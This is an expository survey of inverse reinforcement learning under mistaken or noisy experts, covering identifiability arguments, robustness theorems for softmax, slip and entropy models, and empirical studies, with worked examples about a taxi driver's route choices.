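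*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests what happens when an observer learns both the reward and how the expert plans. The researchers simulated 12 types of agent, some optimal and others short-sighted, overconfident or noisy, in 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. A neural network learned to plan as the agent did. One version of the network started as a nearly optimal planner, and another did not. The researchers then measured how much true reward a planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

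On average, the planner collected 86.4% of the possible reward with the head start and 2.6% without it. Yet the version without the head start better predicted what the agents would do in grids with new walls. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version with the head start. An observer who picked the version with the better predictions would therefore have picked the one whose reward was nearly useless for planning.

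### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann make a more general argument. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the person's complete policy π, meaning what the person would do in every state, and looks for a planner and reward such that p(R) = π.

They first prove that behaviour alone does not restrict the reward. For any reward, there is a planner that produces π regardless of it. A driver with such a planner might hate every road they take. Observing the driver in more cities doesn't help, because the planner can prescribe fixed behaviour for those cities too. So whatever an observer does on the driver's behalf, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the driver's behaviour.

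Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. They then give three simple pairs that fit any deterministic policy:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does
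- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does

A program for any pair that fits can be used to compute π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of these three pairs. Each of the three therefore has a program at most slightly longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits.

The next premise is that the intended split, the one people would consider reasonable, is much longer than this. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. A reasonable split has to include the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, it has to capture why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for deciding, despite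 a long search.

The weakest premise is that the intended split is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, which requires more than the split being complicated. If people have something like a planner that acts on a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both. The three useless pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one, since they need that program and a few more instructions. Similarly, in physics, a list of everything that ever happens would fit all observations, but it is no simpler than the real laws if the shortest way to write it is to calculate it from them. However, the intended split also specifies which actions are mistakes, and this could take many extra bits unless there is a simple way to work it out from the behaviour.

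The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this premise. If a planner p and a reward R produce the person's behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. The two pairs differ in length by only a few bits. That can still matter, since a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit would favour a pair that is 10 bits shorter by about 1,000 to 1. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and observing more behaviour couldn't correct a wrong choice, because both pairs produce the same behaviour.

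Accounting for running time doesn't solve the problem either, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. The pair with zero reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself, and the other two can be made almost as fast if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

### What sparsity adds to simplicity

Assuming that mistakes are sparse restricts the planner to producing behaviour that is optimal for the reward in nearly every state. The table shows how many mistakes each explanation implies if the expert is nearly optimal.

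| Explanation | States where the expert errs |
|---|---|
| The intended planner and reward | A few |
| Fixed behaviour, with a reward of 0 for everything | None |
| A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does | None |
| A reward of −1 for whatever the expert does | All |
| The intended planner and reward with signs reversed | Nearly all, for single choices between two roads |

The assumption that mistakes are rare rules out the last two explanations, so it answers the argument about reversed signs. But it doesn't rule out the two explanations with no mistakes, and an observer who minimises mistakes would prefer both to the intended one.

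To exclude those, the observer also has to restrict the reward. Requiring a margin rules out the reward of 0 for everything. Allowing only a few features, such as distance and tolls, usually rules out a reward for whatever the driver happens to do. These restrictions don't come from the driver's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They don't think needing such assumptions makes the problem impossible, and hope that a few weak ones will be enough.

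Paul Christiano made a related argument in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He also imagines an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation, and gives that observer unlimited computing power. He argues that even then, nobody knows how to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Making a model of behaviour more accurate only helps a machine imitate the person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour to leave out. Christiano calls this model "the main affair", and he expects a full description of human imperfections to be about as hard to write as a full description of human behaviour.

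He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are approximately rational and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubts the same approach would work for designing a city or running a company, so the taxi driver is one of the easier cases.

The observer might not need a full list of mistakes if they could give people more information and more time to think, and rely on what people would then choose. But the observer would still have to decide which conditions lead to good judgement. People also infer each other's goals every day with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

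Shah and colleagues tested a more practical approach, in which the observer already knows the reward for some tasks. A neural network used 7,000 such examples to learn how an agent planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Pursuing the inferred rewards collected 89.5% of the possible reward on average. This works only if the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks, which is more plausible for similar tasks, such as two taxi trips, than for different ones, such as a taxi trip and a pension plan.

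### Information missing from the record

An apparent mistake may also be a good choice based on something the observer can't see. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors choose between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for everyone else. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. An observer might conclude that B is always better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues argue that whether to infer mistakes or missing information depends on whether the observer trusts the data or the doctors more.

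Their method trusts the doctors and estimates how much information would have to be missing. It first fits an ordinary maximum causal entropy model with one reward for all patients. It then keeps that reward fixed and adds an adjustment for each patient n:

r_n(x, a) = r(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) · z_n,k,a.

Here x is the recorded state and a is the treatment. The function κ is close to 1 when x is near the point μ_k and close to 0 when x is far from it, so each number z_n,k,a changes the reward of one treatment in one region of states. The method looks for adjustments that make the doctors' actions probable, and it keeps them small by penalizing the absolute value of every z. A patient's adjustments stay the same throughout treatment, and the method penalizes them only once per patient, so a single hidden fact can explain many decisions with little added penalty.

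Benac and colleagues tested this by hiding information. They used 500 simulated cancer patients, each with 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy, and real intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The records contained 14 clinical variables and the time, and doctors could give fluids, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither.

| Data | What the observer sees | Actions matched without adjustments | Actions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
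|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All variables but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and variables of little relevance | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

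The adjustments grew as the researchers hid more useful information, but hiding variables of little relevance made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the size of the adjustments reflects missing information when information is missing. The increase in matched actions is weaker evidence, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to the treatments that same patient received, which partly guarantees a better match.

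The experiments also can't show that the intensive-care doctors made few mistakes. Even with all recorded variables included, the average adjustment was 5.63. This could reflect things the doctors saw at the bedside, differences between doctors, or errors. The method would treat a doctor's mistake as missing information because it assumes that the doctors are nearly optimal.

Economists also usually attribute odd actions to payoffs that only the person sees. The standard model, described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), draws new values for these payoffs at every step, so their effects look like random mistakes.

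Hidden information that lasts longer can leave a recognisable pattern. In one of Benac and colleagues' simulations, an agent came to two forks, and one hidden fact determined its choice at both, so it went left both times or right both times. Independent slips wouldn't link the two choices, but a long lapse of attention or a driver's bad habits could. Linked choices are therefore evidence against independent slips, but not against mistakes in general.

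### Changed goals, false beliefs and difficult choices

A driver who turns away from the station may have decided to buy fuel. People readily accept this kind of explanation. In two experiments in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, people judged what a moving agent wanted. A model in which the agent could change its goal matched their judgements best, and a model with a single fixed goal matched them poorly. These experiments tested how people interpret detours, and the actual causes of detours may be different.

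If the observer allows the expert's goal to change at any moment, they can explain every mistake as a change of goal. The observer must therefore penalise changes of goal, just as they must limit the number of mistakes. A temporary goal explains a driver's detour well if the driver stops at a petrol station before continuing to their destination, but not if they turn off the route and immediately come back.

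False beliefs are harder to distinguish from preferences because they can produce long, sensible plans. A driver who never uses a bridge may dislike it or think it is shut. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes the student overvalues immediate rewards might conclude the student enjoys writing through the night.

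An agent's false belief can help an observer who knows about it infer what the agent wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent choosing whether to risk falling into a hole to reach a reward. A rational agent avoids the hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so an observer can't tell from its choice which reward is larger. An optimistic agent ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward.

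An expert may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies "no-regret" learners, whose average loss compared with the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can infer only which action such an agent prefers in each state, not how the other actions compare. Odd choices should become rarer with experience if they come from learning, but not if they are slips made at a fixed rate.

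An expert who makes contradictory choices may not have made a mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people who have several aims and no fixed way to trade them off. A driver might care about both speed and safety, and be unable to compare a fast, dangerous road with a slow, safe one. The driver still has to take one, and may choose differently on different days. Neither choice is wrong, but an observer who assumes a single reward has to treat the driver as indifferent or count one choice as a mistake.

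### Evidence beyond a single choice

An observer who can watch what happens next, or speak to the driver, has a better chance of separating these explanations.

| Why the driver took the back road | The same situation again | After seeing or hearing that it is the slower road |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Usually takes the main road | Turns round if it is worth it |
| Something the observer can't see | Takes the back road whenever the hidden condition returns | Carries on and may give a reason |
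| A changed goal | Depends on the goal that day | Carries on to the new destination |
| A false belief about which road is faster | Takes the back road again | Changes route |
| A liking for the back road | Takes the back road again | Carries on |

Repeated choices are most useful for recognising slips. If a driver has a 5% chance of taking the wrong road on each visit, the chance of doing so on all of the next three visits is 1 in 8,000. A driver who takes it all three times almost certainly has a reason, but that reason could be a false belief rather than a preference. Repetition doesn't separate the two, because both lead to the same choice every time. To tell them apart, the observer needs to change what the driver believes, for example by correcting the misleading sign at the roundabout.

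The driver's own corrections can help tell a slip from a preference, even after a single odd choice. Suppose slips and deliberate detours are equally common, and drivers turn round after 80% of slips but only 5% of deliberate detours. If a driver turns round, the probability that the original turn was a slip rises from 50% to 94%. The observer could also ask the driver to mark which of the day's trips they regret.

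Sometimes the best evidence is inside the decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose it to Bob to flatter him. A program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good would suggest that she wants to win. One that uses Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances and calls when they are bad would suggest that she wants to lose. Both programs can produce the same call, so to tell them apart, the observer has to know what the quantities inside them stand for. This is much harder with a human brain than with code whose variables have descriptive names.

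All of these tests need an assumption about which evidence to trust. A reward of 1 for whatever the driver does also fits the U-turn, so a driver might in principle enjoy taking the wrong road and coming back. An observer who treats the U-turn as a correction assumes that people's second thoughts are usually closer to what they want than their first. That is reasonable for a missed turning, but less certain for harder choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. They may have corrected a mistake or simply found the argument persuasive.

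## What happens when the assumed noise model is wrong

Behaviour alone doesn't show how an expert errs, so the observer has to assume an error model, which will rarely be exactly right. The observer may assume softmax errors when a driver actually slips at random, or random slips when the errors are softmax. The driver may also have a bad habit, which neither model describes. The harm from a wrong model depends largely on how freely the observer lets the reward vary.

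### What softmax gets right about a slipping driver

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate describe a mismatch with two behavioural models, f and g. The observer believes f, but the expert follows g. With unlimited data the observer learns the expert's whole policy, g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and settles on a reward R_H for which

f(R_H) = g(R*).

The model f is robust to g if R_H is equivalent to R* for every possible R*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, so that the observer never sees behaviour that f cannot produce.

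Their theorem about softmax covers unrestricted rewards. An observer who assumes softmax infers a reward with the right optimal policies, whatever the true reward is, if and only if the expert meets two conditions:

1. The expert takes every action in every state with a probability above zero.
2. In every state, the expert's most likely actions are exactly the ones with the highest Q-value.

The conditions are enough because the observer looks for Q-values that reproduce the observed probabilities under softmax, which gives the most likely action the highest inferred Q-value. By the second condition, that action also has the highest true Q-value. So the inferred and true rewards have the same best actions in every state, and therefore the same optimal policies.

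Uniform slips meet both conditions. The best action has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| and every other action has ε/|A|, which is smaller whenever ε is below 1. The slip rate may also differ between states, and the driver may slip onto some wrong roads more often than others, as long as the best road is still the most likely choice. If two roads are equally good, the driver has to use them equally often, or the observer will think the less used one is worse.

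Other kinds of rare mistake can break the second condition. Suppose a driver lapses to the right on 10% of choices and to the left on 2%, and otherwise chooses by softmax with β = 1. When the left road is better by less than about 0.18, the driver still goes right more often than left, and the observer infers the wrong preference. A few dishonest drivers in a mostly honest fleet can also break the condition, because they may be the only ones who ever use the back streets of a detour, which would make their choices the most common ones there.

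The theorem does not cover the sizes of the gaps. Suppose a driver with two roads at each junction slips 10% of the time and then picks a road at random, so that he takes the wrong road 5% of the time. A softmax observer with β = 1 infers a gap of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 at every junction, whether the wrong road adds a minute or an hour. Now suppose the observer must hire one of two replacement drivers. The first takes the wrong road at three junctions, losing 1 each time, and the second takes it at a single junction, losing 60. Ignoring discounting, the observer estimates that the first loses 8.8 and the second 2.9, so it hires the second, who actually loses 57 more. Skalse and Abate prove that a softmax observer is guaranteed to rank all policies correctly only if the expert also chooses by softmax, though possibly with a different β.

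The optimality model tolerates no mismatch at all, since even rare slips make the wrong roads look as good as the right one.

The maximum causal entropy model looks like plain softmax but is more fragile when the noise model is wrong. It infers an action's reward as the logarithm of the action's probability (with β = 1), apart from potential shaping. At a two-road junction with a slip rate of 10%, the right road then has a reward of −0.05 and the wrong one −3.00. A road without junctions has a reward of 0 because it offers no choice. Ignoring discounting, a wrong turn onto such a road therefore has a higher total inferred reward than the right route if it avoids at least 58 junctions. Plain softmax doesn't have this problem because it gives the best action at every junction the same shaped reward of 0.

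### When the reward has only a few weights

Observers commonly describe the reward with a few weights, such as one for time and one for tolls. Skalse and Abate show that their theorems hold almost unchanged when rewards are restricted in this way. But the assumed model must still be able to reproduce the expert's policy, and with few weights it often can't.

The example of 100 choices between two roads fails this requirement. If a driver errs 1% of the time regardless of trip length, softmax matches that rate on 1 km trips only if θ is 4.6 and on 10 km trips only if θ is 0.46, so no single θ fits both. More data won't fix this. If half the trips are 10 km long, the softmax estimate settles at about 2.09, and the model still predicts errors on 11% of short trips when the true share is 1%.

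If slips are equally common on all trips, an observer who fits a single weight at least learns which road the driver prefers, but an observer who fits two weights may not. Suppose the company pays all tolls, so the driver cares only about time and takes the faster road 95% of the time at three kinds of junction. The observer has unlimited data and fits softmax with one weight for minutes and one for euros.

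| Share of choices | Time saved by the faster road | Its toll compared with the other road | Driver takes the faster road | Softmax prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 minutes | The same | 95% | 97% |
| 25% | 1 minute | €5 lower | 95% | 75% |
| 50% | 1 minute | €1 higher | 95% | 46% |

The observer concludes that the driver would spend 3.7 minutes to avoid a toll of one euro, and misidentifies the driver's preferred road at half of all choices. The driver's slips on the 60-minute choices cause this. Under softmax, those slips are plausible only if a minute is worth very little, so the observer needs the toll to explain why the driver is so reliable when only one minute is at stake. The junctions with a €5 difference shift the estimated toll weight in the wrong direction, and they affect it more than the more common junctions with a €1 difference do.

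A mixture of softmax and slips would fit all three rows exactly, with a large weight on time and none on tolls.

### A slip model for a softmax driver

The opposite mismatch, in which the observer assumes uniform slips but the driver follows a softmax, causes less error in the inferred best actions. The observer gets the best fit by treating the most frequent action in each state as the right one, and a softmax driver's most frequent action is the best one. This also holds when the reward has few weights. The true reward makes the most frequent action best in every state, so with unlimited data no other reward can leave fewer mistakes. Another reward can tie with it only if it also makes those actions best.

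Even so, the slip model would not count as robust here under Skalse and Abate's definition. Uniform slips make all the wrong roads at a junction equally likely and softmax usually doesn't, so the observer sees behaviour that the slip model rules out.

With limited data, the slip observer will often be wrong about close calls. If a softmax driver takes the better road 52% of the time, the observer needs about 1,700 visits for a 95% chance that the majority choice is the better road. Those errors matter little, since the gap between the roads is only 0.08. Poor predictions for high-stakes choices are a bigger problem. If a softmax driver with θ = 1 errs on 16% of a mix of short trips, a slip observer expects the same error rate on a 10 km trip, but the true rate is about 1 in 22,000.

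### Bad habits

With an unrestricted reward, both observers mistake the driver's bad habit for a preference, but they still correctly infer the best actions at the other junctions. A machine that follows the inferred reward on the same roads copies the driver, including the habit.

With few weights, the error can spread to other junctions, but the observer also has a chance to notice it. Suppose one trip in 100 is 10 km long, and the driver takes the wrong road on all of those trips and no others. The softmax estimate is then 2.19 however many trips the observer sees, because every 100 trips contain the same choices. An observer who allows for slips still infers a strong preference for the main road and treats the wrong choice on each long trip as a slip. The explanation is wrong, since a slip wouldn't happen on every long trip, but the inferred preference is right. The observer can rely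 on this only while the habit affects a small share of the choices that bear on a weight.

### Small changes in behaviour

The 2023 theorems classify two rewards only as equivalent or not, so they don't distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between rewards. They remove potential shaping and S′-redistribution from each reward by choosing its smallest equivalent, scale the results to length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards put all policies in the same order and 1 if they put them in opposite orders. A small distance guarantees that an observer who optimises one reward won't lose much under the other.

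They then prove that a small error in the predicted policy always leads to a small error in the inferred reward if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous behavioural model, including softmax and the entropy model, has this property.

Opposite rewards can produce almost the same policy. If the main road is better by 0.01, a softmax driver with β = 1 takes it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worse by 0.01, the driver takes it 49.75% of the time. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because we can add a large amount of potential shaping to each. Both rewards are then large, but they still differ only in the tiny part that affects choices.

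A similar calculation shows how a change in one state can move the whole inferred reward. Suppose a driver passes 100 junctions with two roads each, and the choice of road never affects which junction comes next. The driver is nearly indifferent and takes the main road 52% of the time at each one, so a softmax observer infers that the main road's reward is 0.08 higher at every junction. Then a misleading sign makes the driver take the back road 99% of the time at one junction. The observer now infers a gap of 4.6 in favour of the back road there, almost six times the Euclidean length of the other 99 gaps combined (√99 × 0.08 ≈ 0.8). The inferred reward has moved by 0.68 in the distance above, although behaviour changed at only 1% of junctions.

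This is less of a problem when the driver is nearly perfect. If the driver takes the main road 99% of the time at the other junctions, the same sign changes the inferred reward by only 0.10, because it reverses one strong preference among 100. But the inferred gap at a single junction is still very sensitive to the error rate. If that rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the driver's behaviour changes by less than one percentage point, but the inferred gap doubles.

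Skalse and Abate also prove that a slightly wrong discount factor can lead to a badly wrong reward. Suppose a route has two stages, and we raise the reward for the first by 0.9x and lower the reward for the second by x. A driver with discount factor γ = 0.9 doesn't care, since the changes cancel. For a driver with γ = 0.91, the route is now worse by 0.01x, which is a lot if x is 1,000. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell the two rewards apart and may pick the wrong one. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate had expected nearly correct discount factors to give similar rewards.

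These are all worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to prevent a guarantee. An observer who knows that rewards are modest in size could rule out x = 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions may help, as long as the true reward satisfies them.

### When better models do give better rewards

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2022, apart from the contrived case mentioned earlier. For any record of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct an expert who is almost identical to the assumed model in every state and under every reward, except that the expert is unusually likely to choose the exact actions in the record. These spikes in probability are so narrow that they hardly change the overall policy, but they determine which reward fits the record best. The squared error in the reward weights can then be more than half the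 largest possible. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the construction depends on knowing the record in advance.

Their positive result needs the best-fitting weights to be unique, and it needs both the true and the assumed policy to be strongly log-concave. This means that, for every action in every state, the logarithm of its probability curves downwards as a function of the reward weights θ, with a curvature of at least some constant c > 0. Then

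average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average of D(π* ‖ π̃),

where θ̃ holds the inferred weights and θ* the true ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the assumed action probabilities π̃ are from the true ones π*. The average on the right covers the states that the expert visits. Reducing the error in the model therefore tightens the limit on the error in the reward.

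For 1 km trips under softmax, with θ between −5 and 5, the curvature falls to c ≈ 0.0066 at the ends of the range. Suppose the model predicts a 2% error rate at the true θ, but the driver errs 1% of the time. The divergence is then 0.0031, so the estimate of θ can be off by at most 0.97. The estimate is 4.60 instead of 3.89, which is off by 0.70, so the bound is fairly tight here.

Slips don't meet the condition because their probability either stays the same or jumps as θ changes. The logarithm of that probability has no curvature between jumps, so no positive c exists. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the pure slip model, whether the observer assumes it or the driver follows it.

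Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed model of the demonstrator affect the inferred reward, using three grid worlds and versions of Lunar Lander. In the grid worlds, the demonstrator could head for a goal or settle for a nearer and safer reward of 1, and the reward for reaching the goal had to be inferred. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often a move would go astray, and others cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, the position of the landing pad had to be inferred. Some simulated pilots misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. When they moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to this human policy, the error in the inferred reward fell along with the error in the model.

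This is good evidence that small modelling errors needn't be catastrophic. However, each experiment inferred only one number, so there was little room for one weight to compensate for another, as happens in the toll example. The simulated biases were also persistent misjudgements rather than rare accidents. Skalse and Abate add that weights can be close together and still imply opposite preferences, and that the 2022 paper does not establish how often log-concavity holds.

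### Assuming the wrong level of rationality

A softmax observer can allow for more mistakes by lowering β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when β is wrong. In a grid world, simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of routes or stopped a robot. One observer always assumed β = 1. Another first estimated β from five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards. Both then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

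Assuming too high a β did much more harm than assuming too low a one. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with two short proofs. If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones at any β. If the person mistakenly chooses an option worth g less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βg), so the evidence against the true reward grows with β. They recommend underestimating β when in doubt.

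This doesn't contradict the theorem that a wrong β leaves the order of policies intact. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward that can be scaled up or down to compensate for β, whereas the experiment used very little data and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards.

Fitting β also helped when the simulated people cared too little about the future or paid too much attention to extreme moments. It didn't help with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because their best β varied a lot from one reward to another, which made an estimate from the known tasks unreliable for the new one. In a small study with seven people, fitting β improved inference from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made no difference to inference from comparisons, which the participants found easy.

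None of these tests used an expert who is perfect apart from rare slips. A low β would make such an expert's worst mistakes less surprising, but it would also imply many small mistakes that the expert doesn't make.

In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, an observer with the true model of the expert's bias often did much better than one who only fitted β. Knowing the type of irrationality can even make inference more accurate than it would be with an optimal expert, according to Hong and colleagues' summary of *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). In that paper, an optimistic agent revealed which reward was larger by ignoring a dangerous hole.

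### Three kinds of noise on a small grid

*Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (Perdikis, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, compares several kinds of mistake on a 5 × 5 grid. Perdikis ran maximum entropy IRL with 200 simulated trajectories per run and 100 runs per noise level, then tested whether the best policy for the inferred reward led from the start to the goal.

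| Kind of noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Random action at each step | No failures below a probability of 70%, 2 in 100 runs at 70%, 17 at 80% |
| Distorted policy shared by all trajectories | Some failures even when the chance of distorting each action's probability was 5% |
| Some trajectories with frequent wrong actions | No failures, even with 80% of trajectories affected |

The pattern fits the theory that random actions leave the best move the most likely one, while a shared distortion may make another move more likely. In the affected trajectories of the last row, the simulated expert still made the best move half the time, so it remained the most common move by a wide margin even with 80% of trajectories affected. A fleet in which 80% of drivers were dishonest would be a much harder test, because those drivers may share a distortion.

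Shared distortions also changed the inferred numbers less than random actions did (by up to about 35%, compared with 120%), but caused failures at far lower noise levels. This supports Skalse and Abate's view that the numerical difference between two rewards is a poor guide to how well they work. The grid is tiny and all the experts are simulated, so the percentages shouldn't carry over to real drivers. But maximum entropy inference also performed badly with systematic mistakes in the 2026 portal experiment by Kim and colleagues.

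### Checking the error model

The most direct check is to compare predicted and observed errors by gap size. The observer fits the reward on part of the data, sorts the remaining choices by their inferred gap, and counts in each group how often the expert took the action that the model considers worse. The softmax fit in the toll example would fail immediately:

| Inferred gap | Predicted error rate | Observed error rate |
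|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 46% | 95% |
| 1.12 | 25% | 5% |
| 3.46 | 3% | 5% |

An error rate of 95% in one group of choices suggests that the model ranks the actions there incorrectly. If the error rate falls as the gap in value between actions grows, then levels off above zero, the observer should add slips to the model. Detecting this plateau takes many choices with large gaps. Even 300 such choices without a mistake only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate there is below about 1%. The check is useless if every state has its own reward, because softmax can then fit any choice frequencies exactly.

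Grouping the errors by place and time can reveal other problems. A driver who errs on 5% of choices overall but on nearly every visit to one roundabout has a habit there, or a preference that the features don't capture. A much higher error rate just after a mistake suggests lapses of attention or a bad driver.

It also helps to refit the reward with a different error model, with a slightly different discount factor, or without the few observed choices that influence the fit most. If the toll weight changes from 3.7 minutes per euro to zero when the observer allows for slips, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of error model, when the data should determine it.

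These checks test predictions, but Shah and colleagues found that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still infer a much worse reward. Tasks with a known reward, like those Ghosal and colleagues used for calibration, test the inferred reward directly. A company could pay drivers a fixed sum per minute saved, run its method on their choices, and see whether it recovers that sum. Varying the stakes would also show whether β is stable. A driver who follows the softmax model has the same β at all stakes, but one who slips at a constant rate seems to have a lower β when the stakes are high, so a β fitted to that driver at one level of stakes would be wrong at another.
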